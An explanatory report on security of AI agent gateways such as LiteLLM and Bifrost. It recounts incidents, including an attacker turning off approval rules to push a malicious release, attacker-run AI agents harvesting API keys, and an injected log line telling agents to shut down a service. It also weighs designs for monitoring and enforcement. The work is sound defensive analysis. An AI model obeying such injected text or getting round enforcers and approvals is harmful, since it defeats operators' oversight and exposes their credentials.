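Shriki reports that hundreds of gateways on the public internet were vulnerable and that attackers exploited the flaw on Wiz's decoy servers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covered the additions on 4 September. In June, CISA had added a different LiteLLM flaw, which let attackers run commands. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers using both kinds of flaw against Wiz's decoys.

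Wiz also found gateways that attackers could enter without exploiting a software flaw. Of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways it found on the internet in February, 294 (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026), 191 of these had no key set and would have accepted any key, while the other 103 still used the example. Anyone with administrator access could read every AI provider key stored on the gateway. The 9.6% applies only to gateways reachable from the internet in February, and no comparable later figure exists. A scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but most appeared to be decoys or test systems.

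Under LiteLLM's security policy, a missing master key is not a vulnerability, because the operator is responsible for setting one. But older versions violated the principle of fail-safe defaults by leaving authentication off unless a master key was set, so every visitor to a gateway started without one had administrator access.

The third case, in October, began with a mistake on 27 May. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The team quickly removed the file and identified the keys it needed to revoke, but never revoked the master key.

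On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used that key to enter the platform. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token was the organisation owner's, which gave full control over all of LiteLLM's code, rather than one limited to proposing changes. The attacker used it to steal more credentials, including two engineers' tokens.

The attacker then tried to redirect the release system to malicious code. Approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's powers to turn the rules off. Publishing a release normally also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this requirement to let any two engineers publish a release, which was faster. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

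LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's team noticed it shortly before 13:00 and blocked it on the main Python package site by 13:23. Removing the container images (ready-to-run copies of the gateway) took until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access. Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims may be much smaller, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

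### Operators and people who only installed the package

The September flaw and the default keys endangered organisations that ran LiteLLM as a gateway, but not people who only had the package on a laptop, because they had no gateway to attack.

The March and October releases could harm anyone who installed them. The October malware ran whenever any Python program started on the infected computer, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. A developer who had installed the package to try it briefly could expose every cloud key and password on that computer. LiteLLM advised such people to replace every credential the computer could reach.

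An operator who installed version 1.107.0 on the gateway itself was worse off, because that machine may have held the whole organisation's keys. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. But within about four and a half hours of publishing the release, attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

The malicious releases are weak evidence against gateways as a design, because attackers could have done the same with any popular package. But LiteLLM's own agent platform had the same weakness as a badly protected gateway. Agents shared the platform, and it held a much more powerful credential than they needed.

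### Bifrost and the automated search for gateways

Bifrost, one of the hierarchical gateways in GatewayBench, has had problems similar to LiteLLM's. In September 2026, researchers at the security company JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in it. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) explains that Bifrost's management interface required no login by default. Anyone who could reach it could register a new tool server, and the gateway would run a command to start that server. An attacker could therefore run any command on the gateway and take the keys it stored.

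The standard program accepted management requests only from the machine it ran on, but the official container image could accept them from the network. When JFrog disclosed the flaw, it was not on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Bifrost did well against planted instructions in GatewayBench, but that benchmark did not test how well a gateway protects itself.

Attackers now use AI agents to search for exposed gateways. In November 2026, Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, reported on attacks that Amazon's decoy servers recorded between 3 October and 5 November. Criminals were running campaigns on ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in. The agents' requests to the decoys contained their working memory from the campaigns.

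Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) summarises the rest of Moses's post. In one campaign, agents searched the internet for LiteLLM and similar products, extracted the AI providers' keys, tested them and pooled those that worked. Further searches then ran on AI models billed to the stolen keys. The agents mostly exploited ordinary mistakes, such as unfinished installations, default passwords and management pages without a login. Amazon counted "hundreds of targets" across the campaigns, but the figure comes from the attackers' own records, which show what they tried more reliably than what they obtained.

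Amazon could read these records because the attackers' agents were using the decoys as their AI models. The agents sent the decoys their instructions, tool-call history and findings. A company's agents reveal just as much to whoever controls the company's model gateway.

Attackers find an exposed gateway quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated LiteLLM and two other products. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests, or about 1,100 per decoy per day. Roughly three-quarters of the requests only gathered information, such as which models were available.

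### Thieves take scattered keys too

Supporters of gateways can reply that attackers also steal keys from laptops and web servers, and that a company can protect one gateway better than hundreds of configuration files. There is good evidence for the first claim. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a script that stole 53 decoy Amazon credentials over six days and tried to use each one within ten seconds of stealing it. The script searched for cloud keys and for coding agents' settings files, including one that lists an agent's MCP servers. *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (Markovic, 2026) reports similar searches by attackers posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google web crawlers.

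A simple calculation shows when a gateway lowers the expected loss. Suppose that each credential exists in m copies, and that each copy has a probability p of being stolen in a year. If thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets a given credential is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If a credential has ten copies, each with an independent 2% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is about 18%. If a gateway holds the only copy of every credential, a thief gets them all with probability g, the chance of a break-in there. Assuming each stolen credential causes the same damage in both cases, the gateway lowers the expected loss as long as g is below 18%. The number of credentials doesn't change this threshold because it multiplies the expected loss in both cases.

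But an intruder at the gateway can also remove limits and alter records. If that triples the damage per credential, g has to stay below about 6%. The losses also come all at once, and a retailer that could survive losing one credential every few months might not survive losing 50 in one day. However, scattered credentials can also be lost together, as they were on computers that installed LiteLLM's October release.

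That release partly supports the reply. The malware could not have taken the payment system's key from a laptop that held only a gateway key. A well-run gateway would have reduced the harm from a malicious package, even though the package in this case was itself a gateway.

There is less support for the claim that a company can patch and revoke quickly. LiteLLM noticed the malicious release after about 80 minutes and blocked it on the main package site less than half an hour later. This was a fast response, but the release had still been available for about 100 minutes. Attackers can also move quickly. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes intrusions that went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours.

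People also don't always use the central control they have. LiteLLM could have revoked its master key in May, when it knew it had to. The operators of the 294 open gateways could have closed them by setting a new key, without updating any software. A partial fix can also mislead people. Bifrost 2.0.0 repaired an earlier flaw but not the one that let strangers run commands, so an operator who had just updated might have felt safe.

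### What better protection would have changed

Turning off unneeded features, in line with the principle of economy of mechanism, would have helped most with the flaws disclosed in September. A company that used LiteLLM only for models had no reason to run its MCP endpoint, and few Bifrost users needed to register tool servers over the network. LiteLLM also let administrators write safety checks in Python, which the gateway ran. Wiz found that an administrator could use this feature to take full control of the gateway's container. LiteLLM rated the flaw as low severity because only administrators could exploit it, but anyone could act as an administrator on the 294 open gateways. Turning off features would not have stopped the March and October attacks, which came through LiteLLM's build and release systems.

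Waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided both malicious ones, since each was available for less than three hours. But it would also delay security fixes. An organisation could exempt urgent fixes, but attackers might then label a malicious release as urgent.

Separate log storage wouldn't have prevented any of the three cases, but it limits what an intruder can do after breaking in. If the gateway can add entries to a log on another system but can't read or delete them, an intruder can't browse a year of complaints or hide earlier actions. The intruder can still read new traffic and write false entries, and copying a key from memory may leave no entry at all. JFrog therefore advised Bifrost operators who had left the management interface open to assume a break-in and replace their keys.

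Storing less data also limits what an intruder can steal. PayPal's metrics service calculates statistics from a copy of the traffic without keeping the content. For some uses, the gateway can replace sensitive data with stand-ins before a request leaves the company and restore the originals later. A retailer that handles 1,000 complaints a day and keeps them for a year has 365,000 for an intruder to read, compared with 30,000 if it deletes them after 30 days.

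Deleting logs sooner makes investigations harder. An investigator would have needed at least 136 days of records to find out whether anyone had used LiteLLM's master key between May and October. One compromise is to keep the full text of each call for a month, and only its time, key, tool and amount for a year.

Short-lived credentials would have changed the October case more than any other measure. If the master key had expired after 30 days, it would have been useless by the end of June, even though nobody remembered to revoke it. If the cloud credentials stolen in October had lasted only an hour, many would have expired before the thieves tried them. Amazon's findings suggest that attackers know this, since their agents treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value. But a one-hour limit doesn't stop a thief who tries a key within ten seconds. An intruder who still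 controls the gateway can also keep requesting new credentials, so short lifetimes matter most after the intruder has been removed.

Keeping the credentials in a separate store also helps. PayPal's model list contains only the names of secrets, so someone who copied the list would get no keys. But an intruder who can run commands on a gateway can usually request keys from the store just as the gateway does.

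Narrow credentials limit what an intruder can do while inside. LiteLLM's approval rules stopped the attacker's first attempt to change the release system, and the attacker got around them only by using the owner's permissions. With a token that could only propose changes, the attacker would have needed someone to approve the malicious code. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* recommends restricting each key to the models, projects and spending it needs, and calls the theft of such a key "an annoyance".

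The retailer could do the same with its payment key. The key could permit refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and the payment system could enforce the limit of $2,000 a day. An intruder who took over the gateway could then delete every rule in it and still refund no more than $2,000 a day. But staff would have to raise the limit in both the gateway and the payment system before a busy week, and if they forgot the payment system, it would refuse legitimate refunds.

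## Spreading enforcement over several points

An organisation can write its rules in one place and apply them in several. A single failure then stops fewer agents, and a single break-in exposes fewer keys. However, there are more systems to patch, different points can end up enforcing different rules, and harm involving several agents is harder to notice. Engineers had much the same argument about network firewalls in the 1990s. Official guidance now recommends combining central decisions with several layers of enforcement, but nobody seems to have measured how such designs compare with a single gateway for agents.

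### The dispute over network firewalls

A conventional firewall is a machine at the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet that admits some connections and refuses others. The basic case for this choke point is that one well-guarded machine is easier to look after than hundreds of ordinary ones. *Distributed Firewalls* (Bellovin, 1999) gives further reasons. Most security problems came from faulty code, which encryption doesn't fix, but a firewall keeps most outsiders from reaching the faulty program. Of 13 security advisories that the response centre CERT issued in 1998, nine concerned buffer overflows, programming errors that can let an attacker run code. A firewall also protects old programs that have no login checks of their own and lets an administrator set one policy on outside access.

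These reasons apply fairly well to agents. According to the NSA, many MCP implementations have no authentication, so a gateway in front of them may be the only component that checks a caller's identity.

Bellovin first objected that a conventional firewall assumes everyone inside the boundary can be trusted. By 1999 companies were letting partners into their networks, and employees were working from home, outside the firewall. An intruder who took over one inside machine could attack the others. All traffic also depended on the speed and reliability of a single machine. Many email attachments arriving at once, each needing a virus scan, could slow the firewall for every user, and an AI monitor at a shared gateway has the same weakness. Some companies added more firewalls, but these often needed a complicated and possibly insecure protocol to work together.

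A firewall also lacks information that the machines behind it have. For example, it may admit a packet marked as part of an existing connection, although attackers can fake the mark. The receiving machine can check whether the connection exists. Similarly, a tool gateway may receive a refund request without the complaint that led to it.

Bellovin's alternative was a distributed firewall. An administrator writes the policy once, the company's ordinary management software delivers it to every machine, and each machine accepts or refuses connections itself. The machines identify each other by cryptographic certificates, so their location doesn't matter. In the paper's example, the mail gateway accepts mail from anyone, while every other machine accepts mail only from the mail gateway. This stops an intruder on one internal machine from exploiting a fault in another's mail program.

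The paper still allowed traffic that needed complicated filtering to pass through a central firewall, while individual machines handled the rest. Bellovin conceded that detecting intrusions would be "somewhat harder", because each machine would have to notice suspicious connections and report them. Early products fell well short of the plan. Computerworld found that one vendor's product had no reporting, another applied the same policy to everyone, and a third had no central management.

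### Deciding in one place and enforcing in many

*Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develops a more general version of this idea. Zero trust means that a system never trusts a request just because of where it comes from. NIST separates the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement points, which open or close the connection. One decision point can serve many enforcement points.

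NIST compares a single enforcement point to an airport security checkpoint. Once passengers have passed it, they mix freely in the departure area, and the checkpoint has no further control over them. NIST therefore recommends putting enforcement as close as possible to each resource. It describes three main layouts:

- Software on each device and a gateway in front of each resource: this gives the most precise control, but the organisation has to manage every device.
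- A gateway around a group of resources: this suits old systems that can't have gateways of their own, but it may not protect each resource individually, and people may see resources they have no right to use.
- A single portal: nobody has to install anything on the devices, but the portal learns little about them, and attackers can find it and flood it with requests.

A shared agent gateway most resembles the portal.

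Separating decisions from enforcement leaves a central weakness, because every enforcement point relies on the decision point. NIST warns that an administrator with access to the decision point's rules could disrupt the organisation through an unapproved change or a mistake. An intruder who controls the decision point could approve access that the policy forbids. If an attack or an operating error makes it unreachable, the whole organisation may stop working. An attacker who can only read the rules still learns which accounts are worth stealing.

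NIST proposes logging and auditing every configuration change, and running enforcement in a well-secured cloud or in several locations. It says these measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. In Google's June 2025 outage, for example, running in many regions didn't prevent the failure because one bad policy change reached all of them.

### Central rules with local enforcement

For agents, the closest equivalent of Bellovin's design is a small program beside each agent, here called a local enforcer. A central team writes the rules, and each enforcer checks its agent's calls against its own copy of them. The refund agent's enforcer would approve the $40 refund, and the call would go straight to the payment system.

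Spreading enforcement over several points mainly reduces outages. If the central rule service fails, the enforcement points keep applying the rules they already have, and if one point crashes, only its own agent stops. Spreading enforcement saves little time, because sending an action to a gateway is quick and an AI monitor takes just as long wherever it runs.

The agent must not be able to alter the software that enforces policy on it. Bellovin accepted that users might edit the policy on their own machines, but argued that a determined insider can get around a conventional firewall too, for instance by hiding traffic in an encrypted connection. That argument is less reassuring when the insider is an agent that can write and run code. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) tells developers of highly capable agents to expect the agents to "frequently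 locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

*Moving Application Security* (Bellovin, 2005) proposed signing each policy offline so that malicious software on the network could not change it. A tampered program could still ignore a signed policy, so the program that enforces a coding agent's policy should run outside the environment where the agent runs its code.

Keys are a harder problem. Giving every enforcer the payment key scatters copies across many machines again, while having a central service add the key to each call makes that service the new choke point. One compromise is for the central service to issue short-lived credentials that the enforcers can use until they expire.

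If those credentials last ten minutes, an agent keeps its access for at most ten minutes after someone withdraws it, but a central outage longer than that stops every agent. If they last a day, agents can work through almost any outage, but a thief can use a stolen credential for up to a day.

Limits that apply to several agents also need a shared count. If ten enforcers each apply the retailer's limit of $2,000 a day, the agents can pay out $20,000 between them. If each enforcer gets a tenth of the limit, a busy agent may have to stop at $200 while the others have money left.

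### Separate gateways for groups of agents

An organisation can instead give each group of agents its own complete gateway, with separate rules, keys and logs. Engineers often call these independent units "cells".

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a failure that cells, each with its own gateway and network, could limit. A company adds an outside scheduling component to its customer support agent and gives it broad access. An attacker takes over the component, uses permissions that the system checked only at startup, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. If the refund agent were in a separate cell, the attacker would have to break through another barrier to reach it.

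Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each gateway is down for 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

| | One gateway for 1,000 agents | Ten independent gateways for 100 agents each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 876 agent-hours | 876 agent-hours |
| Agents stopped by one failure | 1,000 | 100 |
| Systems to patch | 1 | 10 |

The expected loss is the same with ten gateways as with one, because each agent still loses its gateway for 53 minutes a year. But if the gateways fail independently, the loss at any one time is nearly always a tenth as large, because two or more would be down together for only about 14 seconds a year. The company would have more outages, but each would be small enough for staff to take over the most urgent work.

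A bad rule sent to all ten gateways removes this benefit because it stops all 1,000 agents together, as it would with one gateway. If such common causes account for a tenth of each gateway's downtime, all the agents are down together for about five minutes a year. If they account for all of it, the agents are down together for 53 minutes a year, the same as with one gateway.

Separate gateways make it easier to release rules in stages. Suppose a bad rule stops every agent it reaches, and staff need an hour to notice and reverse it. Releasing it to all 1,000 agents at once loses 1,000 agent-hours, while trying it first on one gateway that serves 100 agents loses 100. Staged release doesn't suit urgent changes, such as withdrawing a stolen key.

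Each gateway is also another chance to miss a security patch. If each gateway has a 5% chance of being missed and the mistakes are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten stays vulnerable. The expected number of agents behind a vulnerable gateway is 50 in both designs, but attackers who scan the internet automatically are more likely to find a way in when there are ten gateways.

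How much an intruder gains depends on how the company divides its agents among gateways. If it divides them by task, only the refund gateway needs the payment key, but a failure there stops every refund. If it divides them by office, a failure stops only one office's refunds, but all ten gateways need a payment key. The payment system may be able to give each gateway a different key with its own daily limit, which would reduce what an intruder could gain from any one gateway.

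Small gateways also cope less well with uneven demand. Suppose an AI monitor takes two seconds per check and is busy 90% of the time. In a textbook queueing model, one gateway with ten such monitors averages about 3.3 seconds per check, including the wait. Ten gateways with one monitor each average 20 seconds per check, because calls can queue at one gateway while the monitor at another is idle. The gateways could share a pool of monitors, but then a failure of the pool would affect them all.

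### Strict checks only for costly or irreversible actions

Another option is to leave the gateway in place but reserve its slowest checks for the actions that could do the most damage. Podala Narasimha sorts an infrastructure agent's tools by risk:

| Type of action | Development | Staging (a rehearsal environment) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
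| Propose a change for a person to review | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

The retailer could apply written rules to small refunds, refer large ones to a person, and let its agent look up orders freely. This would reduce delay and the number of requests reviewers see. It would also limit the damage from a monitor failure, which would stop only the riskier calls as long as the rest of the gateway was working.

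The weakness is that someone has to classify every action correctly. The tool's name is not enough to classify a refund, because a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund belong in different categories. An agent could also split a $4,000 refund into a hundred $40 refunds, so the classification has to account for earlier refunds to the same customer, which requires a shared record.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring several agents to approve an action with moderate stakes, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. If three reviewing agents each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, all three miss 0.1%. But agents that use the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the combined miss rate could stay close to 10%.

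### A second check at the resource

The system an agent is trying to change can also enforce its own rules. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 architecture does this for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. Changes to a cluster, or group of machines, pass through the Kubernetes API server, just as refunds pass through the payment system.

The architecture deliberately repeats some rules. For example, both the gateway and the API server refuse an agent's request to reduce a running service to zero copies. The gateway can refuse sooner and has more information, such as which user made the original request. The API server's rule still applies if the agent steals a token and calls the server directly.

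The paper follows an attack through these layers. An attacker writes a line in a log file telling any agent that reads it to shut down the checkout service. One agent reads the logs and passes a summary, marked as quoted text, to a second agent that plans changes. If the second agent obeys the instruction anyway, the gateway refuses the request. If the gateway is misconfigured and lets the request through, the API server refuses it.

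Podala Narasimha proposed this architecture but did not test it. The paper gives no attack success rates, delays or costs. It suggests experiments, such as disabling the layers above each check to see whether that check still prevents the harm.

The paper also names "policy drift" as a remaining risk, and its sample rules show how easily this can happen. The table of risk levels lets a person approve a deletion in development. But the sample rule for the API server blocks agents from deleting any running service, so an approved deletion would still fail.

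The sample rule also covers only accounts in the agents' own area of the cluster, but in the proposed layout, changes come from tool servers, whose accounts are in a different area. The paper says elsewhere that the rules should cover both, and it presents its samples as illustrations. Still, if a company copied the rule unchanged, its second check might not apply to calls from the gateway.

A second check is most valuable for calls that the first one never receives. Suppose the gateway catches 72% of harmful refunds and misses the rest, either because they bypass it or because its monitor fails to flag them. If the payment system catches half of the missed refunds, the two together catch 86%. If the payment system repeats the gateway's rules, it will catch some of the refunds that bypassed the gateway but none of those that the rules wrongly allow. Two checks will also block more legitimate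 actions than one. If each wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate actions and their errors are independent, together they block almost 1%.

InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* (2026) also argues for enforcement beyond the gateway, including controls on how tools run and on outgoing connections. But an organisation can enforce rules at a resource only if the resource supports them. A payment provider may let the retailer set a daily limit, while an outside email service may offer no way to restrict who an agent can email.

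### An emergency path

Some work can't wait until a broken gateway is fixed. If nobody has planned for this, an employee under pressure may borrow an administrator's password. To provide a safer option, the organisation can prepare an emergency path in advance, often called break-glass access. For example, two named employees could together unlock a payment credential that expires after an hour. Every use would alert the security team and be recorded in a log that doesn't depend on the gateway.

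The retailer needs to handle only the most urgent cases this way, not all of its agents' work. If five refunds an hour can't wait and each takes ten minutes by hand, one person can keep up. Agents should not have access to the emergency path, because the gateway would then effectively fail open.

The emergency credential gives the organisation a permanent way around its own gateway. An attacker can steal it to avoid the usual checks, or cause an outage to get staff to use it. The payment system should therefore limit how much the credential can refund, and someone should compare the emergency log with the payment records afterwards.

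Podala Narasimha's architecture includes a single rehearsed action for disabling an agent, which withdraws the agent's account, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway. The architecture has no route for urgent work when the gateway itself is down.

### What distribution costs

Gateways end up with different rules because each update has to reach every gateway separately, and any delivery can fail. If a company makes 20 rule changes a year at ten gateways, it has to deliver 200 updates. If each one has a 1% chance of failing unnoticed, an average of two will fail each year, and the chance that all 200 succeed is 13%. Regularly running an automatic comparison of the rules in force at each gateway would find most of these failures.

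Bellovin suggested a stronger remedy for machines that miss a security fix. The company issues new certificates along with the fix, and other machines give fewer privileges to any machine still using an old one. A payment system could similarly refuse calls from a gateway with outdated rules. But if the gateway's update failed, the payment system would refuse every refund sent through it.

Local enforcers may also miss new software. In Bellovin's example, a company distributes security settings for two web browsers, and an employee innocently installs a third that the settings don't cover. An enforcer built into one brand of coding agent has the same problem when a team tries another brand. A gateway that holds the keys can apply its rules to both brands.

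Withdrawing access also takes longer than at a single gateway, where it takes one change. If a company has 1,000 local enforcers and 99% of them receive an urgent update immediately, ten agents keep the old permission, and staff have to find out which ones. MCP doesn't solve this problem because, as the NSA noted in May 2026, it does not specify how to renew or revoke the tokens that clients use to log in.

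The most serious loss is probably the ability to detect patterns across agents. Suppose a thief uses ten agents to send ten refunds of $400 to the same card within an hour. A single gateway can detect this pattern. If each agent has its own gateway, each gateway handles only one ordinary refund below the $500 limit. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a related problem in which several agents together produce a wrong payment, and scattered logs make it hard to tell which agent caused it.

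Collecting all the logs in one place restores much of this view, but usually too late to stop the first few refunds. Collection can also fail. Bellovin pointed out that a machine may lose its connection to the central collector, and that attackers can overload the collector by probing many machines at once. The collected log is also a target, and NIST advises organisations to give such records the strictest protection.

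### What official guidance recommends

No government guidance published in 2026 recommends relying on a gateway alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies wrote the broadest document, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They recommend making central decisions on each action and placing controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. They also advise organisations to separate agents by function, isolate high-risk agents, keep a unified record of agents' interactions, and prevent agents from writing to the logs.

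The same document says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If a retailer followed this strictly, its agent might prepare refunds, but a person would issue them.

The NSA's guidance on MCP, also from May, places agents, tools, models and users in different trust zones. It suggests keeping tools for public data, such as weather reports, apart from tools that handle health or financial records. It also recommends running each tool in a sandbox, filtering outgoing connections through a proxy, and sending records of all tool calls to the organisation's existing security monitoring.

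The NSA is more cautious about proxies that inspect MCP traffic for injected instructions, one of a gateway's main functions. It calls such products "limited" and "still maturing", and advises particular caution with sensitive data. Products have changed since May, but the flaws researchers found in LiteLLM and Bifrost in September suggest the warning was justified.

The October guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA comes closest to endorsing a gateway. The agencies tell organisations to limit agents' network access, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and to route any access the agents need through a monitored gateway. They also call for ways to stop agents quickly and for testing the controls before relying on them. A separate practice in the guidance covers securing the monitors.

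*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes federal guidance issued that month as the government's most detailed on securing sandboxes for AI model tests. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says companies that deploy them may also find it useful. A test environment can often do without most outside connections, while a retailer's agents need them to work.

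US policy for government networks has moved in a similar direction. NIST says the Trusted Internet Connections programme originally had agencies consolidate their outside connections and monitor them at the boundary. The newer version lets agencies apply controls at any suitable point along the data's path. NIST expects most organisations to keep using boundary defences while they move to zero trust.

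### The designs compared

An organisation can combine these designs, and the last three in the table below keep a gateway. The entries are judgements based on how each design works, because no published test compares them.

| Design | Delay | Coverage | Outage size | Credential exposure | Audit record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared gateway | A network trip plus the checks | Calls that reach the gateway | Every agent | One break-in can expose every key | One record of all calls received |
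| Central rules, local enforcement | Slightly shorter | Calls from software that has an enforcer | Usually one agent, or all if a bad rule spreads | Keys on many machines, unless a central service issues short-lived ones | Scattered until someone collects it |
| Separate gateways for groups | Similar, but longer queues if they don't share capacity | Same as one gateway | Usually one group, or all if a bad rule spreads | One group's keys per break-in | One record per group, which staff have to combine |
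| Strict checks only for risky actions | Much shorter for routine calls | Fewer calls get the full check | Routine calls can continue if only the monitor fails | Same as one gateway | Complete if the gateway still logs routine calls |
| Gateway plus a check at the resource | Slightly longer | Also includes direct calls to that resource | Every agent if the gateway fails, or that resource's users if its check fails | Same keys, but a thief can do less with them | Two records that staff can compare |
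| Gateway plus an emergency path | No change in normal use | Adds a route that the gateway doesn't check | Every agent, but people can do urgent work | One more powerful credential to protect | A separate log that staff have to reconcile |
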